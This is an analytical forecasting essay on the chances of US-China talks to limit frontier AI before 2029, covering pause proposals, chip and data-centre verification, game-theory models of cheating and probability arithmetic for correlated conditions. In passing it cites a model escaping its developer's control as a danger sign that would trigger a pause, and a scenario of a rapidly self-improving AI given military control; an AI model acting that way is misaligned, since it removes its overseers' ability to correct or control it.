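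The two governments would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would act by consensus. Either could veto decisions of the technical body that coordinates the checks, and both would keep using their own intelligence services. The consensus rule and the veto partly answer Washington's objection to global control of AI, because neither government would have to accept a decision it opposed. They could also stop the agreement from working whenever the two governments disagreed.

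Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and investors would lose money. China would have to drop its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The halt has no end date and could last for decades. Conditions for lifting it might include years of success in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for a halt does not exist, so they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

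In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course called Plan A, under which AI development would continue at a controlled speed. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, describes the terms. The US and Chinese governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit. The project estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Companies would continue to train models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raised at the same rate.

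During the pause in the mid-2030s, models as capable as top human experts would work on alignment. If that research succeeded by about 2040, the two governments would give trusted AI systems the final say over matters like nuclear weapons. Alexander gives three reasons for not going more slowly: agreements between rivals tend to break down, the untraced 1.5% of chips could produce dangerous AI after a decade or so, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let small facilities do what now takes enormous ones.

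Under Plan A, companies would have to publish their algorithms, and each government would have to let its rival's auditors into its data centres. Each would also give the other the means to disable computing power built after the deal. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes this principle as making progress reversible. A critic's post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how to make computing power visible and deter violations but has no procedure for making decisions. That gap would be serious in a treaty but is less so in an opening proposal, since negotiators would expect to work out the procedure themselves.

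Plan A would later cap the growth of robot production as well as compute. In *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. A per-capita cap would cut into China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to a cap based on current numbers. Bayesian Investor largely supports the plan but would leave robots out of the first deal.

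*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes a scenario in which AI dominates the 2028 presidential election and a new policy follows in 2029. Rodriguez and Cox published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, that places the president's decision in 2028 or 2029. So even in a scenario where Washington acts wisely, the first negotiating session could easily come after 2028.

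A narrower idea is for the two countries to jointly moderate the pace of frontier development. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress suggested that they first define a "genuine security threat" that would require slowing down. A working group of officials, scientists and companies would then compare how each country uses tests and restrictions. Both governments would also commit to publishing research on alignment and keeping models under control.

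This proposal does not specify inspectors or an end date, and at first it would require little of either side beyond some candour. It is easy to accept because it is vague, but for the same reason both governments could comply without restraining anyone. The September summit produced an incident channel much like the "AI red phone" that the think tank wanted, but neither government's published list of results mentioned pacing. A working group on pacing would count as talks on limits only if both governments agreed to negotiate a restriction, such as a duty to pause training when a model showed a warning sign that both sides had agreed on.

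### What each kind of check can show

Most proposals for verification focus on compute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists how much compute there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and running models among the things that can be verified now or soon. The main methods verify different things, and some would be ready much sooner than others.

| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show | Time to prepare |
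|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data centres | Where a government says its chips are | Whether the list is complete | Probably months |
| National intelligence, including satellites | Large sites, their construction and power supply | What the chips are computing | Already in use |
| Tracking chips | Where new chips go after they leave the factory | What their owners do with them | Months for shared records, longer for chips that report their location |
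| Visits by inspectors | How many chips a site has and whether they stay there | What the chips compute, unless inspectors get further access | Ready once governments allow it |
| Monitoring chip use | Whether chips are training a model or only running one | Activity at sites that nobody has declared | One to several years |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Research that needs little compute | Anything that nobody is willing to report | Ready, given legal protection |

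The times for declarations and shared records are rough judgements, because they depend mostly on how quickly officials agree on what to disclose.

Governments could use satellite images to help confirm a list of large data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates the power, compute and cost of the world's largest sites from satellite images and permits, without any inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined one site in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, and found that company announcements did not always match what was happening there. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than either organisation. But images would not reveal whether a building was being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions.

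Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips instead of relying on finding secret buildings. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none left the site. Chips that reported their own location would reduce the need for visits, but they would need better security than current chips have.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder. A data centre could keep a register of its work, and inspectors could repeat a sample of it and compare the results. Another method is to restrict the flow of data between groups of chips, so that each group can run existing models but the groups cannot efficiently train a large one together. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that most such methods needed years of research, though engineers might design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years.

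Engineers made progress on verifying AI computation in 2026. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which network taps record the data passing between machines, and computers with no outside connection check random samples of the records. The related post *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that neither country would have to trust the other's processors. According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, monitoring traffic between a data centre and the outside world would add less than 0.01% to the site's upfront cost. Monitoring traffic inside the building is harder and would probably have to be phased in.

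By August, researchers had mostly agreed on a minimum system, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Amodo, the engineering firm behind *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, is building a pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A frontier data centre has thousands of times as many chips, so success on one rack would not prove much about a whole site. Alexander wrote in July that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, so it would be ready between mid-2027 and mid-2028. That is just early enough for talks before 2029, but the estimate comes from people who want the system built, and engineering projects often run late.

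Checks that reveal only the answer to an agreed question would also ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman say makes arms control rare. Even if Beijing refused to give inspectors access to code and weights, it might accept a sealed machine that reported only whether a training run exceeded the cap, provided its own engineers could examine the machine first.

Limits on research would be harder to check than limits on compute because satellite images cannot show ideas. Scher and colleagues think, however, that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would ban, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to help. Harack expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The promise about military decisions that Trump and Xi made in Shenzhen would therefore be harder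 to check than a cap on large training runs.

### How growing compute shortens the warning time

Even good inspections might not sustain a long pause. The economist Li Gan explains why in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but it has less to learn as the gap closes. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

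T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. Here G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap it closes each month by learning from the leader. In Gan's fuller version, research also speeds up as compute and capability grow. He chooses values for which the follower initially owes 81% of its progress to the leader and needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

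Suppose both countries pause but keep building data centres, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their models stays the same, but a follower that broke the agreement later would have more compute for research and would catch up faster. Catching up would take 12 months if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader would have only that long to discover the violation and respond.

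Inspections have to make cheating worth less, on average, than complying. In Gan's example, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to each country, breaking it without being caught is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the other side discovers the violation in time, the race resumes. If the chance of that is p, cheating is worth p + 3.2(1 − p) on average, which is less than 2.5 once p exceeds about 32%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they would usually miss it.

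As the warning time shrinks, inspectors have to search more intensively to keep p at 32%, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections, because the pause is worth only 1.5 more to it than the race. At the cost Gan assumes, the pause stops being worthwhile when the warning time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months after the pause begins. Halving the cost extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the pause from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and inspectors can confirm it, the pause lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

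Plan A's pause is supposed to last about five years, so on these figures it would fail long before the end. But Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, and he assumes that compute grows fourfold a year. The researcher Tom Davidson quotes figures from Plan A in which compute grows by a factor of only roughly 1.3 to 2 a year during the pause. At those rates, it would take between three and nine and a half years to reach the level that ends cooperation in Gan's example. This adjustment is rough, but it makes a five-year pause look much more feasible.

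Plan A would also narrow the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities, which would make a pause harder to start. In Gan's model, a follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would catch up in only 4.4 months. The pause could not begin at his standard inspection cost, though it could at half that cost. The result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. If it mattered only who first surpassed the best human scientists in every field, a follower that cheated in his main example would still lose, because the leader would get there first after the pause expired.

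### The dispute over building more compute

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson says he thinks growing compute would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous because it would speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Under Plan A, total compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be about 25 (5 × 5) times faster, taking about two weeks instead of a year. If it collapsed in 2040, an explosion would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day.

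Plan A relies on the threat of mutual destruction to prevent this. Each side's data centres would be within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Chips would need regular permission from the rival government to keep running. Davidson doubts that either side could detect a violation and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would want to. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks could here deter a government from punishing a violation, because if it destroyed its rival's data centres, it would expect to lose its own. This is his most persuasive point, since leaders would have to give up a large part of their own economies to enforce the deal.

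He leans towards the opposite approach, at least at first. Governments would stop the growth of compute and let models improve slowly through better software. They could add chips later if this went badly, whereas closing existing data centres would be much harder. The main drawback is that software progress may make models' reasoning harder for people to read. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant thought that heavy restrictions on compute might gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

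Bayesian Investor replies that speed may not be the main source of danger. If researchers learn more about alignment each year, a faster explosion in 2040 could be safer than a slower one in 2030. A reader commenting on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some experiments take time however many chips are available, so a year of progress might not fit into a day. That is a good reason to distrust the factor of 600, but even a fivefold acceleration would leave officials much less time to react. Alignment research also might not advance as steadily as Bayesian Investor assumes.

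Gan's model partly supports Davidson, because the warning time shrinks only if compute keeps growing. A freeze on new compute would also be fairly easy to see from space. But by Davidson's account of Plan A's figures, the United States would have ten times as much compute as China before the deal and less than twice as much by 2040. A freeze would preserve the tenfold gap, so Beijing may find it harder to accept than Plan A, even though it would be easier to check.

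### How an agreement would end

Both governments would want to know how they could get out of an agreement. For *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (July 2026), Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich surveyed arms control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, START and the Paris Agreement. None set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. The treaties mainly covered withdrawal by a single country.

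Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing a compute cap by four standards, ranked roughly in order of importance: a condition should track the real danger, leave governments enough control over their own policy, be easy to verify, and have worked in earlier treaties. These standards conflict. Everyone can tell when a five-year limit has expired, but it would expire whether or not AI had become safe, and companies could spend the fifth year preparing to race. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but a government that disagreed with the council would resent being bound by it.

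He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for resuming development. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances if it gave four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken so far to build a frontier data centre. This would give the members time to react if an outsider suddenly began to catch up.

A cap with a fixed term would probably make talks easier to open. Trump could describe a one-year cap as a test of Chinese good faith, and Xi could accept it without conceding permanent second place. This also fits Gan's result that short pauses are easier to sustain. But a year may be too short to build the inspection system that a longer agreement would need.

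### What could be on an agenda by 2028

The most likely restriction is a requirement to pause training when a model shows agreed danger signs, such as escaping its developer's control. It would build on the incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods, and it would place no burden on companies until a model showed one of the signs. Checking would be weak because each government would depend largely on the other's companies to report their own failures, but a first session could begin before that problem was solved.

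A temporary ceiling on the largest training runs is also plausible, especially if negotiators set it above the size of current runs. The two sides could declare their biggest data centres, compare the lists with satellite images and allow a few visits, while engineers continued to test ways of monitoring chip use. These checks would not give either government high assurance. As algorithms improved, the ceiling would need regular revision and inspectors would have to watch smaller facilities too. A freeze on building new data centres would be easier to observe but is less likely to reach the agenda, because both countries are investing heavily in them.

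A first session by 2028 is unlikely to cover the full MIRI halt or the full version of Plan A. Both require intrusive inspections and large concessions from governments that have not yet published a definition of an AI incident. Their early steps, such as declaring data centres or sharing records of chip sales, are more realistic subjects, but talks about these steps would count as talks on limits only if the agenda also included a restriction on development.

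Unsolved verification problems should lower the chance of talks only modestly. Either government might refuse to start if it expected a deadlock over inspections, but both of the more likely restrictions could start with existing checks, and the two governments could design better ones as part of the negotiation.

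## Combining the conditions when they are correlated

Two forecasters could agree on the probability of each condition and still differ severalfold on the probability of all three, because they disagree about how likely fear, attention and willingness are to occur together. Their estimates for the individual conditions can't show which forecaster is right.

D stands for perceived danger, S for salience and C for a preference for cooperating over racing. Each condition has to hold in both Washington and Beijing by about mid-2028.

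### The chain rule and the bounds

The joint probability, the chance that all three hold at once, follows from the chain rule:

P(D, S, C) = P(D) × P(S given D) × P(C given D and S)

"P(S given D)" means the chance of S in futures where D holds, which may be very different from the chance of S overall. The rule is a theorem, but people misapply it when they use overall chances where conditional ones belong.

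Suppose, for illustration, that the overall chances are 0.6 for D, 0.5 for S and 0.4 for C. These are higher than the estimates for the real conditions, to make the arithmetic easier to follow. If the conditions were independent, so that learning about one would not change a forecaster's estimates for the others, the joint probability would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

Without any assumption about how the conditions are related, the probability that all three hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4. Out of 100 equally likely futures, D holds in 60, S in 50 and C in 40. All three can hold in at most 40, because C holds in only 40. D and S must overlap in at least 10 futures, since 60 and 50 add up to 110, but the 40 futures with C could all lie outside that overlap, in which case all three would never hold together.

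Getting from the conditions to talks takes two more numbers:

P(talks) = P(all three) × P(talks given all three) + P(not all three) × P(talks otherwise)

The last product is the chance that talks happen with at least one condition missing. In the example, suppose the chance of talks is 0.5 if all three conditions hold and 0.05 otherwise. If the conditions are independent, the overall chance of talks is 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.05 = 0.104, or about 10%. Using the lowest and highest possible chances that all three conditions hold gives 5% and 23%.

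A chance of one half is reasonable even for two governments that fear the technology, care about it and would rather restrain it together, because either could still make the talks wait for something else. *MAD problem* cites people familiar with the Geneva meeting of 2024 who said the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety unless Washington first lifted its chip controls. The conditions might also come together only in mid-2028, which would leave officials barely enough time to arrange a first session.

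### A serious incident as a common cause

If all the conditions hold, the most likely reason is an event that made each of them more likely. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance of a serious AI incident early enough to matter, and that such an incident would raise the chances to 0.9 for D, 0.9 for S and 0.7 for C. For the overall chances to stay at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the chances without an incident must be lower. The incident contributes 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of the 0.6 for D. The remaining 0.33 must come from the 0.7 chance of no incident, so the chance of D without an incident is 0.33 / 0.7 = 0.471. The same calculation gives 0.329 for S and 0.271 for C.

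Suppose also that the conditions are independent once we know whether the incident has happened. The joint probability is then the sum of two products.

| | Chance | D | S | C | All three | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.567 | 0.170 |
| No incident | 0.7 | 0.471 | 0.329 | 0.271 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Overall | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | | 0.20 |

The joint probability rises from 0.12 to 0.20, although no condition has become more likely overall. The chain rule gives the same answer. S has a 0.59 chance given D, and C has a 0.57 chance given both, so the joint probability is 0.6 × 0.59 × 0.57, or about 0.20. The correlations behind this increase are weak, only about 0.2 between any two conditions on the usual scale from −1 to 1.

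But a government could also respond to an incident by trying harder to win. Bessent's argument for keeping the American lead, reported by AsiaOne, is a mild form of this reaction. Suppose the incident raises D and S to 0.9 as before but lowers C to 0.2. To keep C at 0.4 overall, its probability without an incident must be (0.4 − 0.06) / 0.7 = 0.486.

If an incident occurs, all three conditions hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162, which adds 0.3 × 0.162 = 0.049 to the total. If no incident occurs, the probability is 0.471 × 0.329 × 0.486 = 0.075, which adds 0.7 × 0.075 = 0.053. The total is about 0.10, slightly lower than if the conditions were independent.

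| Assumption about the example | All three | Talks |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions never all coincide | 0 | 5% |
| An incident makes governments want to win | 0.10 | just under 10% |
| Independence | 0.12 | just over 10% |
| An incident makes governments want restraint | 0.20 | 14% |
| C occurs only where D and S also do | 0.40 | 23% |

Even when the reaction to an incident is hostile, talks are somewhat more likely after an incident (12%) than without one (8%), because the incident still brings both fear and attention at once. An incident would make the full set of conditions less likely only if it pushed C below about 0.1. When an incident makes governments want restraint, the difference is much larger (31% after an incident and 7% without one). A forecaster who accepted these numbers should expect to change the estimate sharply on the day of an incident and lower it gradually while none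 occurs.

### Would fear lead to restraint?

Theorists disagree about which reaction is more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that international cooperation reduces both the dangers of advanced AI and the risk that an opponent gains a decisive advantage. It also argues that if the leading countries understood the risks of a race, their incentives would on balance favour cooperation. In its illustrative decision matrix, the value of not racing rises from 3 to 5 once cooperation and deterrence are available.

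*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a "warning shot", a limited disaster that people often expect to make governments more cautious. In its model, a catastrophe does equal harm to the country that builds the decisive AI and the one that comes second, so the prospect of catastrophe doesn't reduce the advantage of coming first. Each country still has a reason to move first because the winner takes nearly everything. If each also rates its own odds of winning above its rival's, the warning shot speeds up the race.

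The two arguments differ mainly over what a government thinks its own restraint would achieve. In the stag hunt, danger made restraint more attractive because a country that held back could avoid at least part of the harm. If the rival is certain to build the system anyway, holding back avoids none of that harm. An accident in a government's own laboratories should therefore encourage restraint more than one in its rival's, because the government could prevent a repetition by itself. *Strategic Preemption* also allows an important exception, which is that a warning shot can change the race if it changes the payoffs. Governments can change the payoffs with inspections or penalties.

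History fits neither theory neatly, since after Hiroshima Stalin both raced to build a bomb and let his diplomats negotiate over controlling it.

Almost all the direct evidence on how fear of AI relates to cooperation comes from surveys of people who don't make the decisions. In 2019, GovAI, a research centre then based at Oxford, reported an experiment in which American respondents all read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. They then judged whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if this made the race worse, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

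On average, people weakly agreed with both statements. The correlation between their answers was −0.05, so a person's view on one statement barely predicted their view on the other. Of those who supported cooperation, 29% also supported more military investment. If the public saw cooperation and military investment as opposites, the correlation would have been strongly negative.

Some respondents had also read a short news article first. One version quoted Elon Musk on the risk that the race would lead to a catastrophic war, and it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, which slightly supports the cautious reaction. But another version, which warned of the same kind of war and quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, had no clear effect. A third, in which a security official urged heavy investment, did not change opinion much either. Since the two warnings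 about the same kind of war had different effects, the wording or the messenger may matter more than the danger described.

We can infer little about D, S and C from the near-zero figure. It relates two policies, neither of which is a belief about danger or a measure of priority. The respondents were American, they answered before most people had used a chatbot, and the investment was military. GovAI planned to survey Chinese respondents later. A correlation across people at one moment also may not match the correlation across possible futures. For example, the most worried Americans might be the keenest on cooperation even if a frightening event would make the country as a whole more hawkish.

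A newer and much larger survey is weak evidence for the hawkish reaction. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, analysed answers from 9,000 people in nine countries, with 1,000 each in the United States and China. After allowing for other attitudes, each additional point on a seven-point scale of perceived AI risk went with 0.10 points more support for military uses of AI, whereas they had predicted less support. The effect of perceived benefits was over four times as large.

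One explanation is the security dilemma: people who find AI frightening may also expect rival armies to have it and not want their own to go without. Another is that people who score high on risk think AI is important. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish these explanations. Their risk scale also combined existential threats with job losses and voter manipulation, and people can accept military AI without wanting to race. Still, the relationship had the opposite sign from the one they expected and was fairly consistent across countries.

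Two other American surveys are less useful here than their titles suggest. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that people who knew more about AI attached more importance to American leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. However, that finding concerns knowledge of AI, not fear of it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. This is relevant to how much political room a president has, but it does not show whether the voters who most feared AI were the ones who made that choice.

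*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes the only experiment on how imagining an AI crisis affects forecasts of US-China cooperation. It was a pilot with just 42 people, from a Telegram channel for readers of LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a main subject. About half first imagined being the US president and learning that a Chinese AI had begun to improve itself rapidly, and that China would soon give the AI control of its military. In the scenario, the president's advisers unanimously recommended a military strike. These participants decided whether to authorise the strike, then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation within the next 100 years. The others gave estimates without reading the scenario.

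| Event within 100 years | Without the scenario | With the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to develop new biological or chemical weapons with AI | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
| Most AI research moved to a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher in the group that read about the crisis, with a combined p-value of 0.040, so chance alone would produce a result this strong about one time in 25. But 38% of the same group, presumably eight people, had just authorised the strike. Thinking about a crisis may have made cooperation seem more likely because the alternative looked so bad, or it may only have made every dramatic outcome easier to imagine. The participants were also predicting what governments would do over a century, not what frightened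 officials would want by 2028. The sample was 42 people from one online community, so the result justifies running a proper experiment but not much more.

This evidence can't establish whether the correlation for C is positive or negative. The case for a positive link between danger and salience is much stronger, because leaders seldom give time to a threat they do not believe in. For C, the definition of D somewhat favours restraint, because a government that fears the technology itself has less reason to think winning the race would make it safe. The hawkish reaction remains a serious possibility if an incident raises officials' fear of China more than their fear of AI.

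### The two capitals and the calendar

Correlation also arises within each condition, because each has to hold in both countries. In the example, the 0.6 for danger could come from a 0.75 chance that Washington is convinced and a 0.8 chance that Beijing is convinced if Washington is. Suppose Beijing's chance is only 0.4 if Washington is not convinced. Beijing's overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and a forecaster who multiplied the two countries' overall chances would get 0.525 instead of 0.6. Making the same mistake on all three conditions would compound the error.

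Evidence about danger tends to reach both governments, and Singer writes in an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that recognition of extreme risks "is no longer one-sided".

American and Chinese preferences for restraint may be negatively correlated. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reported that Bessent credited the American lead for a "wholesome" dialogue. Chinese strategists, however, dislike negotiating when China is behind. If both attitudes carried over to talks on limits, a wide American lead would make Washington more willing and Beijing less so, and a narrow lead would do the reverse. The chance that both preferred restraint could then be lower than the product of their separate chances.

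A common cause can also make both conditions less likely. A crisis over Taiwan would make AI a lower priority for both governments and leave each less willing to restrain itself. S and C would still be positively correlated, because they would fail together. For a given overall chance of each, this correlation concentrates the successes in the years without a crisis.

Some forecasters have tried to estimate such a link directly. On Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?*, 11 people gave a treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and a 5% chance if it did not. The gap and the group are both too small to be strong evidence. The gap also does not necessarily mean that a ban would have made a treaty less likely, since a ban might only have been a sign of bad relations. But asking for the chance of one event given another is a better way to find a correlation than asking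 for the chance of each separately and guessing how they are related.

The conditions also have to overlap in time. Public attention might peak in early 2027 and fade before Beijing came to fear the technology. Combining the chances that each condition holds at some point before mid-2028 would therefore count futures in which the three never hold at the same time. An incident in October 2028 would come too late for most purposes, even if it convinced everyone, unless the presidents took it up at a summit already scheduled.

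Correlation over time can also cause an error in the other direction, because treating successive periods as independent overstates the chance of success. Suppose the joint probability is 0.12 in each of three successive half-years. If the half-years were independent, the chance of success in at least one would be 1 − 0.88³ = 0.32. But many of the obstacles, such as Trump's dislike of new rules or Beijing's suspicion of inspections, will probably persist. If nothing changed between half-years, the chance over the whole period would still be 0.12. The true figure would lie between the two, probably closer to 0.12 while the same two presidents are in office.

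### Mistakes in breaking an event into parts

The most common error is to multiply the conditions' overall probabilities as if the conditions were independent, which usually makes talks seem less likely than they are. In the example, this gives 0.12 instead of the correct 0.20. The proportional error grows as the conditions become less likely, because rare conditions that share a cause occur together far more often than independent ones would.

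A forecaster can also break the event into too many steps. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, gives an example from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies out to about 2% overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chances at 75%. A candidate who has passed four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given him higher chances at the later stages.

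People also avoid extreme probabilities, so multiplying a long list of steps can produce too low an estimate even when they use conditional probabilities. Suppose a forecaster divided the opening of talks into ten steps, from a first private proposal to booking a room, and gave each a cautious 80%. The product would be 11%. But once two presidents have agreed to negotiate, most of the remaining steps are close to certain. If each of the ten steps were given 97%, the product would be 74%.

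The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should give up the method. His worst example was a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman accepted that people can misuse such calculations but partly defended the approach. His defense has merit, because someone who guesses the chance of talks directly still has to assume something about how fear, attention and willingness are correlated, and nobody else can see that assumption. A sensible precaution is to use few steps and to estimate each one by imagining a future in which the earlier steps have already happened.

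Counting one incident twice makes talks look too likely. In the example, the overall chances of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 already include the possibility of an incident. A forecaster who treated them as the chances without an incident, and then added the incident, would get 0.3 × 0.567 + 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.25 instead of 0.20. The overall chances would have risen to 0.69, 0.62 and 0.49 without any new evidence. It is easy to make the same mistake with real events, such as the hacking incidents of July 2026. The estimates for danger already include those incidents, so they cannot also justify raising the final figure.

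Treating the three conditions as necessary ignores how the present dialogue began. Neither government had shown that it would prefer mutual limits to racing, but the trade talks in New York provided a venue, a date and senior officials who already knew each other. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented the alert system there as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty.

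Talks on limits could begin in a similar way, as one item in a package that both presidents wanted for other reasons. They could also begin out of mutual fear, as the missile talks did, or because one side wanted to look responsible. The trade route is weak while chip controls are excluded from the talks, because negotiators cannot offer what Beijing most wants in exchange for restraint.

Listing every such route and adding up the chances would be just as wrong. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that if each of many alternatives gets a slightly generous probability, the total is bound to be large. Five routes at 4% each would add 20 percentage points to the estimate, but this could count the same summit several times, since it might be a trade package, a publicity exercise and a response to fear of a rival. It is safer to estimate a single probability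 for all the other routes together.

### The estimate from the three conditions

The evidence on each condition supported central estimates of 30% for danger, about 40% for salience and 18% for a shared preference for restraint. If the conditions were independent, the chance of all three would be 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.18, or about 2%. Because they are correlated, we have to multiply the chance of each condition given the earlier ones. These conditional chances are judgements, as are the original estimates.

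If both governments feared advanced AI, both presidents would probably make it a priority, though other disputes could still crowd it out, so a 65% chance seems reasonable. The 18% estimate for the last condition was already based on a 50% chance that both governments would prefer restraint if both saw the danger. Presidents who were personally involved would be a little more likely to prefer restraint, but they might still rather win, so the chance is probably not much higher than 55%. The joint probability is then 0.30 × 0.65 × 0.55, or about 11%, which is below the upper limit of 18% set by the least likely condition.

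If all three conditions held, the chance of talks that met the definition before 2029 might be 60%. That is higher than in the example because Trump and Xi have been meeting often and could announce a negotiation themselves. However, a quarrel over chips or a deadlock over inspections could still prevent such talks, or they could start too late. If at least one condition is missing, 4% seems fair. The two governments have already opened one AI dialogue without a shared wish for limits, but neither has yet put restricting development on the agenda.

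The result is 0.11 × 0.6 + 0.89 × 0.04, or about 10%. The same figures would give 5% if the conditions were independent and 14% if they overlapped as much as possible. Less favourable judgements at every step (20%, 50% and 40% for the conditions, then 50% and 2% for talks) lower the estimate to 4%. More favourable ones (45%, 75% and 65%, then 70% and 7%) raise it to 21%. Both extremes require every judgement to be wrong in the same direction, which is plausible because a forecaster who misjudges Trump's view of the danger will probably misjudge his priorities too.

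More than a third of the 10% comes from the other routes, and the 4% assigned to them is the number with the least evidence. Lowering it to 2% would reduce the estimate to 8%. Doubling it would raise the estimate to 14%, as would the greatest possible overlap between the conditions.

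## Checking the estimate against published forecasts and revising it

Published forecasts are a useful check on the 10% estimate because the people who made them started from different assumptions.

### The published numbers

No published forecast seems to cover whether the two governments will open talks on limits. The closest is probably a small May 2026 prediction market on whether the Trump administration would announce a US-China AI safety channel by May 22. It had only seven traders and a total volume of $72, according to Struct's *Will Trump announce a US-China AI safety channel*. The market concerned a risk dialogue, and negotiations alone did not count under its rules.

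Forecasts of agreements are more common. Metaculus has asked about an agreement to limit frontier AI and about a treaty. Its *Forecasting AI Futures* shows that few people answered the treaty question. Manifold's *AI Singularity Props* lists a signed agreement among possible events of 2026. The AI Futures Project gave a probability for its own Plan A, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

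| Source | Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" | June 2026 | 144 | 9% |
| Metaculus | Will both "be party to any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development" by 2030? | October 2024 to August 2025 | 22 in August 2025 | 20%, falling to 16–17% |
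| Metaculus | Will both have signed such a treaty by 2030? | January 2025 | 19 | 35% |
| Manifold | Will both sign an agreement restricting frontier AI research before 2027? | March 2026 | – | 6% |
| Manifold | Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by the end of 2033? | March 2026 | 9 | 23% |
| AI Futures Project | Will Plan A "or something like it" happen? (no deadline) | July 2026 | The plan's authors | 5–20% |

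The first row corrects the number of forecasters given in the introduction. The 9% comes from 144 people, not 49. Metaculus prints the count above each question in its list, and the 49 people had answered the next question, about the size of the American lead.

Events hardly changed the treaty forecast. It fell from 20% in October 2024 to about 17% in August 2025. Over that period, Trump returned to office and the Biden-era dialogue lapsed. The deadline also came ten months closer, which alone would lower the forecast from 20% to 17% if the chance of a treaty is the same every month. Either forecasters thought the change of president made no difference, or few of them updated their answers.

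### From agreements to talks

Governments have to talk before they can agree, so the two probabilities are related:

P(agreement) = P(talks) × P(agreement before 2029 given talks)

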